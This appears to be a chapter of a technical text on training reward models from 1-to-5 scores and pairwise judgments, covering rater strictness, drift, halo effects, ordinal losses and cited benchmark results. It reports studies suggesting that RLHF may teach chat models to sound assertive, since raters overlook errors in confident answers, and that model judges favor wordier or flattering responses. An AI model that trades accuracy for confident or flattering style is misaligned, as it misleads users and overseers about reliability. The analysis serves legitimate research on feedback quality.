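The probability of a score of exactly k is P(score ≤ k) minus P(score ≤ k − 1), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's score. Suppose the thresholds of a 1-to-5 scale are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For response A, which has a reward of 1.2, the chance of a 4 or lower is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the chance of a 3 or lower is σ(−0.7), or 33%. The chance of exactly a 4 is the difference, about 36%, so if the rater gives a 4, the loss is 1.03.

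The model uses only the order of the scores. If raters rarely give a 5, training can raise the top threshold without widening the gaps between the others. But the model assumes that raters' random errors follow the same pattern for every response.

Developers can also fit separate thresholds for each rater, so that the reward describes the response and the thresholds describe the person. Imagine a strict rater whose thresholds are all 1.5 higher:

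| Score for response A (reward 1.2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 4% | 12% | 18% | 36% | 31% |
| Strict rater | 15% | 30% | 24% | 22% | 9% |

The typical rater's most likely score is a 4 and the strict rater's is a 2, but both are consistent with the same reward. Regression would have averaged them to 3. Thresholds can also account for other ways of using the scale. The outer thresholds are far apart for a rater who avoids the extremes, and all four are close together for a rater who gives mostly 1s and 5s.

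Thresholds can't account for differences in taste. If A has a higher reward than B, no set of thresholds makes B's expected score higher, even for a rater who prefers B. Fitting thresholds also takes many ratings from each person, and those ratings have to overlap with other people's. If one rater alone judged all the cooking questions and gave low scores, you can't tell from the data whether the rater was strict or the answers were poor.

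Raj (2026) tested a simpler correction in *PEBS*. In the PRISM dataset, people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a straight line from a finished reward model's rewards to the person's scores, with a slope for how widely they spread their scores and an offset for how high they scored overall. Lines based on few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulled them toward the average. Using individual lines instead of one line for everybody reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the offsets, and that part remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards. People use the scale differently, but correcting for it in this way left most of the error in place.

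Ordinal models also work for preference strength, with the reward gap in place of the reward. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ordinal models to train three small language models on Nvidia's graded preferences, and compared the results with margins, weights and soft labels. Across the three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, their main ordinal model came first in seven of twelve comparisons. Margins beat weights in five and lost in seven, which suggests that neither is better in general.

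The ordinal model did predict the strength of a preference clearly better. On new pairs, it came within one step of the human answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best alternative. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label by one step to imitate raters with a consistent bias. Average benchmark accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels, and they say the thresholds compensated for the shift. The test used one set of thresholds for all raters, so it doesn't show how well separate thresholds for each rater would work.

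### Learning from score classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used absolute ratings to train simulated robots. A person watches a clip of one or two seconds and puts it in a class such as "bad" or "good". The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over the clip and rescales the totals so that the worst clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. Boundaries then divide this range into classes. If R is the clip's rescaled total, the probability of a class with boundaries at L and U is proportional to

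e^(−k(R − L)(R − U))

The constant k sets how consistent the ratings should be. The product (R − L)(R − U) is negative when R is between the class's bounds, L and U, and positive when R is outside them, so the class that contains the clip gets the highest probability. With two classes, a boundary at 0.6 and k = 10, a clip with R = 0.8 has an 88% chance of being rated "good".

The method sets the boundaries according to how often the rater gives each rating. If someone calls 30 of 100 clips good, it puts the boundary just below the 30 clips with the highest predicted totals. A strict rater therefore gets a higher boundary, much as in an ordinal model with separate thresholds for each rater.

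Twenty non-experts each spent half an hour rating clips and half an hour comparing them, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, but 8.7 comparisons. In the two tasks with a measurable result, robots that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. Most participants also found rating less demanding. However, each task had only six or seven participants, and judging a two-second clip is much quicker than reading two long answers. In a separate test, one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight classes, and three to seven worked best.

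The method ignores all differences between clips in the same rating class. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first to quickly find out what is good, then comparisons to separate similar clips. They also warn that people may rate less consistently as they tire.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to rank responses correctly but doesn't have to get the size of its rewards right. They call this correct ranking order consistency. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 lead to the same choice as 12 and 4, or any other pair in the same order.

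The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore only one option. Sun and colleagues also train a classifier to look at a single response and predict whether it won its comparison. Any standard classifier will work, and its output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. For the egg responses, the loss is −log σ(1.2) for the winner plus −log σ(−0.4) for the loser, or about 1.18. Sun and colleagues tested this method in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and different amounts of error in the labels, and found it an effective alternative. One weakness is that a good response that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad response that lost to a mediocre one.

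Raj's correction made people's scores easier to predict, but the reward model picked the preferred response 68.3% of the time with or without it. The correction is a straight line with a positive slope, so it doesn't change the order of the scores it is applied to.

Some kinds of training depend on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. The usual algorithms weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength 1, a reward gap of 0.8 between A and B makes the ideal trained model multiply its original odds of writing A instead of B by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If every reward doubles, the order stays the same but the multiplier rises to about 5. A developer can undo a uniform change like this by adjusting the penalty, but not one that stretches some gaps more than others. In one of Raj's reinforcement learning tests, training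 on uncorrected rewards collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on corrected rewards remained stable.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

A fair comparison of regression with Bradley-Terry requires scores and preferences for the same responses, and Nvidia had both for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues built all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

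| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

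The best regression model and the best model trained only on preferences score almost the same on RewardBench. With about 3,000 prompts, chance can move a score by around half a point. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of each model and reported the one that did best on RewardBench, which makes small gaps even less reliable. They conclude that the rating format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the ratings, including preference strength.

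Combining the two worked best. The model first learned what a helpful response looks like through regression, and training on preferences then refined it. Wang and colleagues raised the result to 94.1 by extending the second stage's change to the model's weights by about half. Reversing the stages gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry rewards start far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression has to predict.

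The preferences contained information that the scores did not. When Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness scores into pairs and used these for the second stage, accuracy was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The difference was clearer when they trained chat models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judge compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model, real preferences gave a win rate of 40.4% and converted scores gave 32.6%. The choice among plain, margin and scaled losses changed the win rate by less than a point.

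Wang and colleagues also used the 94.1 reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further. On Arena Hard, where a model judges responses to 500 difficult prompts, its score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time. Part of the gain depended on the training algorithm, REINFORCE. With PPO, the more common choice, the same reward model raised the score only to 58.6. The responses also grew about 27% longer, and model judges tend to favor length, but AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, also showed a large gain. They didn't repeat the training with a reward model from each loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better loss improves the final chat model.

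### Reward models in 2026

A reward model from Nvidia ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024, with a score of 94.1. The benchmark has since become much less useful for telling strong models apart. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 93.6 for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

Newer tests are harder. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Most offer one good response and three worse ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. RM-Bench tests whether a model's scores reflect small differences in content rather than style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a table of RM-Bench results in which Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, a regression model that had scored 92.0 on RewardBench, gets 69.5. The best model in Skywork-Reward-V2, a series trained on preference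 pairs, gets 96.0 with 8 billion parameters.

These gains seem to come more from data and base models than from new losses. The best Skywork model was trained on 40 million pairs, while a version of the same size trained on less data scores 92.8. Another Skywork model of that size, built on a different base model, scores only 82.6. Both differences are larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry in Nvidia's experiment. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses for the first Skywork models and found that plain Bradley-Terry gave the best balance across categories.

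A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good reward. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* finds that higher-scoring reward models can still show as much social bias as lower-scoring ones. Raj cites a study of personal preferences in which reward models' accuracy on pairs of responses barely predicted how well the resulting chat models performed, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31.

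## Why scores on a 1-to-5 scale are hard to trust

A reward model learns the errors in the ratings it is trained on along with the judgments, and changing the loss function removes only some of those errors. Most errors in 1-to-5 scores have a known cause and at least a partial remedy.

### Strict and lenient raters

Two people can have the same opinion of something and still give it different scores. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) give the example of rating how positive the word "good" is from 1 to 9, where one person may answer 7 and another 8. Raj's work on the PRISM dataset suggests that people who rate chatbots commonly differ in this way, since accounting for how high each person tends to score made the scores easier to predict.

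These habits do the most harm when different people rate different models. Suppose models A and B each answer five cooking questions equally well. A lenient rater sees only A's answers, and a strict rater sees only B's.

| Model and rater | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, lenient rater | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.4 |
| Model B, strict rater | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 |

The models seem to be a full point apart, but the gap comes entirely from the raters. If the raters had swapped models, model B would have led by a point, and if both had rated both models, each model would have averaged 3.9. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the gap stays the same size but becomes more statistically significant.

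The usual correction is to normalize each rater's scores:

normalized score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

This works if the raters have judged similar sets of responses, because any difference between their averages then comes from the raters. In the example, it gives both models an average of 0, which is correct, but it would give the same result if model A were a point better. When each rater has seen only one model, no formula can separate the rater's effect on the scores from the model's, and ordinal models with separate thresholds for each rater can't either. Assigning responses to raters at random prevents the problem with almost no extra work.

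A normalized score shows whether a response was above the rater's average, but not whether it was good. Normalizing also can't restore a distinction that the rater never recorded. If a lenient rater gives a 5 to both a good answer and an excellent one, their normalized scores are still equal.

The correction also requires knowing who gave each score. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data don't identify the raters. The researchers instead grouped scores by their position in each list of annotations, and they warn that this may add errors.

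### Unclear boundaries between scores

When a response falls near the boundary between a 3 and a 4, the same person may give it a 3 one time and a 4 another. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured this kind of inconsistency by having people rate words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The same people rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different score the second time in 37% of cases.

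The average change was 1.27 points, and the smallest possible change is 1, so at least 73% of the changes must have been exactly one point. People seem mostly to have wavered between neighboring scores. A 1-to-5 scale has fewer boundaries, so it would probably produce fewer changes, but each change would cover a larger part of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe this as a dilemma, because people may want to put an item between two points on a coarse scale but may be overwhelmed by a fine one.

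The usual remedy is to describe each score in words, which researchers call anchoring the scale. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of whether video generators can continue a picture in a way that makes physical and logical sense. On its scale for reasoning quality, a video gets a 4 if it mostly satisfies the prompt and has only minor reasoning issues, and a 3 if it partially satisfies the prompt but has clear reasoning errors. Deciding whether an error is minor or clear is easier than choosing between bare numbers, but borderline cases remain.

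Worked examples can settle some of these cases if they are consistent. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes guidelines for scoring the objects, actions and physics in generated videos. In one example, the video should show a mechanical grabber releasing two balls of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging metal balls. None of the expected actions happens, but the guidelines give the video a 2 for action because a Newton's cradle is present. Yet they also give it a 2 for objects, partly because the cradle is missing. In another example, with dominoes, none of the expected actions happens either, but the action score is 1. A rater who studied both examples still wouldn't know which action score to give a video in which none of the requested actions happens.

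Getting good anchors therefore means writing them for every attribute, trying them out and correcting the contradictions. New cases can still come up later, as they did for Nvidia.

### Crowding

Many raters favor one part of a scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the middle as an example. Scores can also cluster because the responses are alike, as with coherence in HelpSteer2.

When most scores crowd around one value, many responses tie, and a tie doesn't show which response is better. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, two randomly chosen responses tie 20% of the time. If 85% of scores are 4s and the rest are spread evenly over the other values, they tie about 73% of the time.

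Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, found crowding at both ends of the scale. They were training a model to ask questions about research papers, as a peer reviewer would. At first they scored the questions from 1 to 5 on three attributes:

- effort, or how much thought it takes to answer the question
- evidence, or whether specific content from the paper supports the question
- grounding, or whether the question is about what the paper actually contains

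After a quarter of the annotations were done, more than 85% of the scores were 1 or 5. In the final version of the study, annotators scored each attribute 0 or 1.

The pilot suggests that the raters were already using the 1-to-5 scale to give yes-or-no answers. However, the raters were the researchers themselves, who probably had firmer ideas of the three attributes than hired raters would have. The questions may also have been clearly good or clearly bad. In the final version, questions by human reviewers passed each attribute about half the time, while those by Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest model tested, passed 1% or 2% of the time. Sharma and colleagues don't compare rater agreement on the two scales, so the pilot doesn't show that the yes-or-no version was more reliable.

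Ratings also lose less information when they cluster at both ends of the scale than when they cluster at one score. If 85% of scores are split evenly between 1 and 5, and the rest are spread over 2, 3 and 4, two random responses tie about 37% of the time.

Developers can reduce crowding by choosing harder prompts or by rewriting the anchors to split the most common score in two. Adding points to the scale helps only if raters can reliably make the finer distinctions.

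### Drift

A rater's standards can change while they work. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. A rater who sees ten poor responses first may give a decent one a 5, then see much better responses and wish they had saved the 5 for those. Tiredness or a change in working conditions could also shift a rater's standards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state systematically distort preference labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model and the chat model.

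In the repeat test by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, people changed their scores more often when more time had passed between ratings. Drift could explain this, but so could memory, since someone who answered 3 a few minutes ago may remember that answer and repeat it. The test also doesn't show whether people became stricter or more lenient.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. For example, raters can score some earlier responses again without being told they are repeats. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated 180 of 3,207 items, which adds about 6% to the work if every rater repeats that share.

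Shuffling the responses is even easier. If a rater scores all of model A's responses before any of model B's, drift in the rater's standards looks like a difference between the models. If the order is random, the drift becomes noise that mostly averages out. Drift has less effect on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because raters usually score those responses one after the other.

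### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one strong impression of a response affects a rater's judgment of its other qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of this while checking whether their raters were paying attention. One group of crowdworkers gave each language model answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A different group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as false statements, irrelevance and self-contradiction.

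Some of the answers were responses to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer and then expect to find errors in a bad one. These raters were answering yes-or-no questions, so specific questions alone don't prevent halo effects.

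A second experiment tested the effect of tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. Separate groups judged overall quality, errors, and how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

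Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that a confident tone raises the score, because better answers may also sound more confident. The results on factual errors are stronger evidence, since the researchers varied the tone deliberately and checked the facts. They acknowledge that their own judgments could have been biased too.

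If people overlook errors in confident answers, RLHF may teach a chat model to sound confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models in the experiment at similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one model, which differed from the others in other ways besides its use of human feedback.

One remedy is to have separate people judge each attribute, or to have the same people judge one attribute at a time. Both require several readings of each response. Wu and colleagues tried the second approach with a model judge. The correlation between its scores for a video's reasoning and its consistency over time was 0.77 when it scored them together and 0.38 when it scored them separately. However, its overall scores matched human scores less well when it scored attributes separately, with a rank correlation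 of 0.56 instead of 0.63. Wu and colleagues suggest that people's scores for different attributes also tend to rise and fall together. That could be a halo effect, or videos with faulty reasoning may usually have other faults too.

### One number for several qualities

Even a careful overall score doesn't show how the rater weighed one quality against another. Hosking and colleagues estimated these weights by using the ten error marks to predict the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the answers, too few to reveal much about their effect. A reward model trained on these scores would probably learn that refusing is worse than getting a fact wrong, though some developers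 would want the opposite, at least for medical questions.

Pothiraj and colleagues collected separate scores for the objects, actions and physics in each of 195 videos, plus an overall score. The overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with physics, 0.66 with actions and 0.44 with objects. The video generators usually got the objects right, so the object scores probably varied less, which lowers their correlation with the overall score. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people cared least about the objects.

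Developers can avoid hidden weights by collecting a score for each attribute and choosing the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues give reasoning a weight of 0.4, and consistency over time and visual appeal 0.3 each. The weights are now open to discussion, but a high score on one attribute can still make up for a low score on another:

| Video | Reasoning | Consistency | Visual appeal | Weighted total |
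|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right events, average picture | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Wrong events, excellent picture | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |

If the test is whether generators can predict events, the first video is clearly better. Requiring a minimum reasoning score would separate the two, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

### Averaging ordinal scores

Unequal steps between scores can reverse a comparison of averages, sometimes even when the steps are not very unequal. Suppose four people rate models A and B. Model A gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and model B gets 2, 2, 4 and 5. Model B has the higher average, 3.25 against 3.

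Now suppose a 2 means "I couldn't use this" and a 3 means "I could", so the step between them is much larger than the others. Replacing the scores 1 to 5 with 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 keeps their order and reflects the larger step. Model A's average is now 5 and model B's is 3.75, so model A ranks higher.

Neither model is ahead if we look only at the order of the scores. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives 16 pairs. B scores higher in the eight pairs that include its 4 or 5, and lower in the eight that include one of its 2s. B's lead therefore comes entirely from assuming that the steps between scores are equal.

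The average rating equals the value of the lowest score plus an amount for each higher score. That amount is the difference in value between the score and the one below it, multiplied by the share of ratings at or above that score.

| Model | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Model A gains half of the step from 2 to 3, and model B gains half of the step from 3 to 4 and a quarter of the step from 4 to 5. A leads whenever the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the step from 3 to 4 plus half the step from 4 to 5. If all the other steps are equal, the step from 2 to 3 only has to be slightly more than 1.5 times their size for A to lead.

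The same table shows when averages can be trusted to rank two models. If one model's share is at least as high as the other's in every column, and higher in at least one, that model has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the scores in order. Readers can check this if researchers publish the distribution of scores along with the average.

The median isn't always better than the average. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, averages gave better results than medians or the most common score. A median doesn't reflect how far the other scores are from the middle, which is useful information when the steps between scores are roughly equal.

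### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of scoring each one. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. Strict and lenient raters can agree completely because they don't have to decide what a 4 means.

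Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this method with their nine-point scale on 3,207 English words and phrases. For the rating scale, 20 people scored each term. For best-worst scaling, they made 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term in eight sets, and ten people judged each set, so each method produced about 64,000 annotations. They also tested workers on terms with known answers and discarded all annotations from anyone who got fewer than 70% right.

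Researchers measured reliability by randomly splitting each method's annotations in half, calculating scores from each half, and comparing the two resulting rankings of the methods. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the rank correlations.

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
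| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall difference is small but statistically significant. It is much larger for phrases such as "nothing wrong", which are harder to place on a scale. The study included only 83 positive phrases of this kind, but the result suggests that the advantage of comparing items grows as the items become more complex. If so, the advantage could be larger for chatbot responses, which the study didn't test.

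Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations as the rating scale to reach the same reliability of 0.95. However, each of its annotations covers four terms, so at three annotations per term, people read 12 terms for every term on the list, compared with ten for the rating scale. This hardly matters with single words, but when the items are long responses, reading takes up much of the time and the saving might disappear.

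The method is close to the ranking OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Like that ranking, it can't show whether the best response in a set is any good.

### When 1-to-5 scores are reliable

Some recent studies report good agreement on 1-to-5 scores. In Wu and colleagues' study, 15 people scored about 1,400 videos. They had an hour of training on examples and common failures, and a written description of every score. At least two people rated each video. If two raters differed by more than 1 point on any attribute, or three raters differed by more than 2, more people rated the video until it had at least four ratings. The researchers then averaged all the ratings, including the original ones.

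Krippendorff's alpha was 0.723 for reasoning, 0.648 for consistency, 0.649 for visual appeal and 0.744 for the weighted total. The total probably had the highest alpha because errors in the three scores partly cancel out.

These figures describe the ratings after the extra round, which tends to raise agreement. Suppose two people give a video a 1 and a 4, and two more people each give it a 3. The average squared difference between raters falls from 9 to about 3.2, although nobody has changed their mind. Videos on which the first two raters agreed by luck don't get extra ratings. Agreement was therefore probably lower in the first round than after the extra one. The extra ratings also at least double the cost of rating a disputed video that started with two raters.

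The wide range of quality also raised alpha. The weakest generator's videos had an average total of 1.2 and the strongest generator's 3.8. Alpha is higher when the videos differ more, because the disagreement expected by chance is then larger. If the average squared difference is 1 between raters of the same video and 4 between ratings picked at random, alpha is 0.75. If the videos are more alike and the difference between random ratings falls to 2, alpha is 0.5, even though the raters are just as precise. Researchers who compare only the best models can expect lower agreement than Wu and colleagues found.

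Pothiraj and colleagues show how much averaging can help. In their pilot, three students scored each of 50 videos from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.592 on average across the four scores. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how reliable the average of the three ratings is, was 0.840. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of one:

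reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.592 and k = 3, the formula gives 0.81, close to the reported figure. It also shows that each additional rater helps less than the one before:

| Raters per response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The higher figure applies only where several people have rated the same item. The full dataset has 780 scores, one for each of four questions about 195 videos. The lower figure is the better guide for a video with a single set of scores.

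Training can make single ratings more consistent. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five professional annotators rate pairs of generated videos on three attributes, each with a three-point scale, to train a reward model. The annotators first rated 200 pairs independently, discussed their disagreements and repeated this until agreement stopped changing. On a later sample of 1,000 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. About 5% of the pairs were attention checks, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed them.

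In a single practice round of this kind, five people each score 400 videos on three attributes, for a total of 6,000 scores. The scale had only three points, so the result is indirect evidence about 1-to-5 scores. Discussion teaches raters to agree with one another, but they may still disagree with the people who will use the model.

All three teams rated videos, which may be easier than checking the facts in a long written answer. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, but only 0.64 for factual errors.

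Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so averaging didn't cancel them out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, or about half a step on a 1-to-5 scale. The majority's judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't express a preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion on it.

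A less drastic option than removing raters is to give the consistent ones more weight, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* does. The researchers report that this improved the trained models. But a rater who always prefers the more confident answer is also consistent, so this method would not correct the bias that Hosking and colleagues found.

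## Scores compared with pairwise judgments

Pairwise comparison is the usual remedy for unreliable scores because raters don't have to agree on what a 4 means. But it has some faults that scores don't have.

### Agreement and ties

The fairest way to compare the two formats is to have the same people judge the same items in both. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) with 150 Chinese paintings of three types. Five experts for each type scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They also compared pairs of paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

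The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as they gave scores, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they used equal numbers of judgments.

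Pairwise comparison also produces fewer ties than scoring. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers judged how well messages about vaccines suited a reader's opinions. Scores from 1 to 5 left 19.5% of pairs tied, compared with 8.5% for direct comparison.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) gives similar figures for model judges. Each of its 403 pairs has one response that uses what is known about the user appropriately and one that doesn't. When judges compared the two responses, they picked the right one in 89.0% of pairs. When they gave scores, they rated the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and rated the wrong one higher in about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would make scoring right in about 81% of pairs. Comparison was therefore more accurate overall, but when the scores differed, the right response almost always had the higher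 one.

People don't always make the same choice when they compare the same two responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

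### No absolute level

Pairwise judgments record which of two responses people prefer, but not whether either is good. Suppose one response says to boil a soft egg for 20 minutes and another says an hour. Most people would prefer 20 minutes, and a reward model would learn to score that response higher, although both times are far too long. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because if two evenly matched models improve equally, each still wins half the time.

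Comparisons within separate groups also can't show which group is better. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared landscapes only with landscapes, so their comparisons don't show whether the best landscape is as good as the best figure painting. Scores do, if the experts use the scale the same way for both.

### Close calls

When two responses are about equally good, an irrelevant difference may decide the comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges. The researchers made pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, but rewrote one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing the responses directly.

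In another test, Tripathi and colleagues took the response that a judge had ranked lower and changed its style but not its facts. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairs judged by direct comparison and 9% of pairs judged by scores.

In a further test, the researchers made responses that broke some of the formatting instructions sound more assertive. Judges that compared these with fully correct responses then made many more mistakes, especially when only one or two instructions were broken, while judges that scored them did about as well as before. This is evidence against the explanation that scores look stable simply because the scale is too coarse to register small changes. All four judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, so people and newer models may behave differently. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss errors in assertive answers even when they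 judge one answer at a time.

Leaving out the tie option can create a preference where there is none. An earlier study had language models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model answer that it was indifferent, and the earlier study's main findings didn't replicate. These choices were about values instead of chatbot responses, but human raters without a tie option face the same problem.

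The order of the two responses can also affect the judgment. In *The Format is the Filter*, three model judges sometimes compared a response with an identical copy. DeepSeek and Qwen models called a tie at least 95% of the time, but a Nemotron model did so only 42.3% of the time and usually favored the copy shown first. When the responses differed, the DeepSeek and Qwen models slightly favored the second. Showing every pair in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

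### Cycles

Suppose one person ranks the egg responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A reward model can't reproduce this cycle, because A's reward can't be above B's while B's is above C's and C's is above A's.

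A single judge can also produce cycles by caring about accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's preferences can look incoherent when they are a mixture of several consistent orderings. When Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback responses, they found inconsistent sets of three preferences in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger.

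Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives lower bounds on the chance that at least one exists. For n responses, one of the bounds is

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. This gives 44% for 30 responses and more than 99% for 300. One in 18 is also the chance of a cycle when three people each rank three responses at random. Real raters usually agree more than that, so cycles are probably rarer in practice.

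Cycles do occur between models. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found one in Chatbot Arena votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro still beat every other model. Every dataset that Gharat and colleagues checked had a model that beat all the others, so cycles made only the order of the lower places uncertain.

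### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments. That is 15 comparisons per prompt for six models and 1,225 for 50, whereas scoring 50 responses takes 50 judgments.

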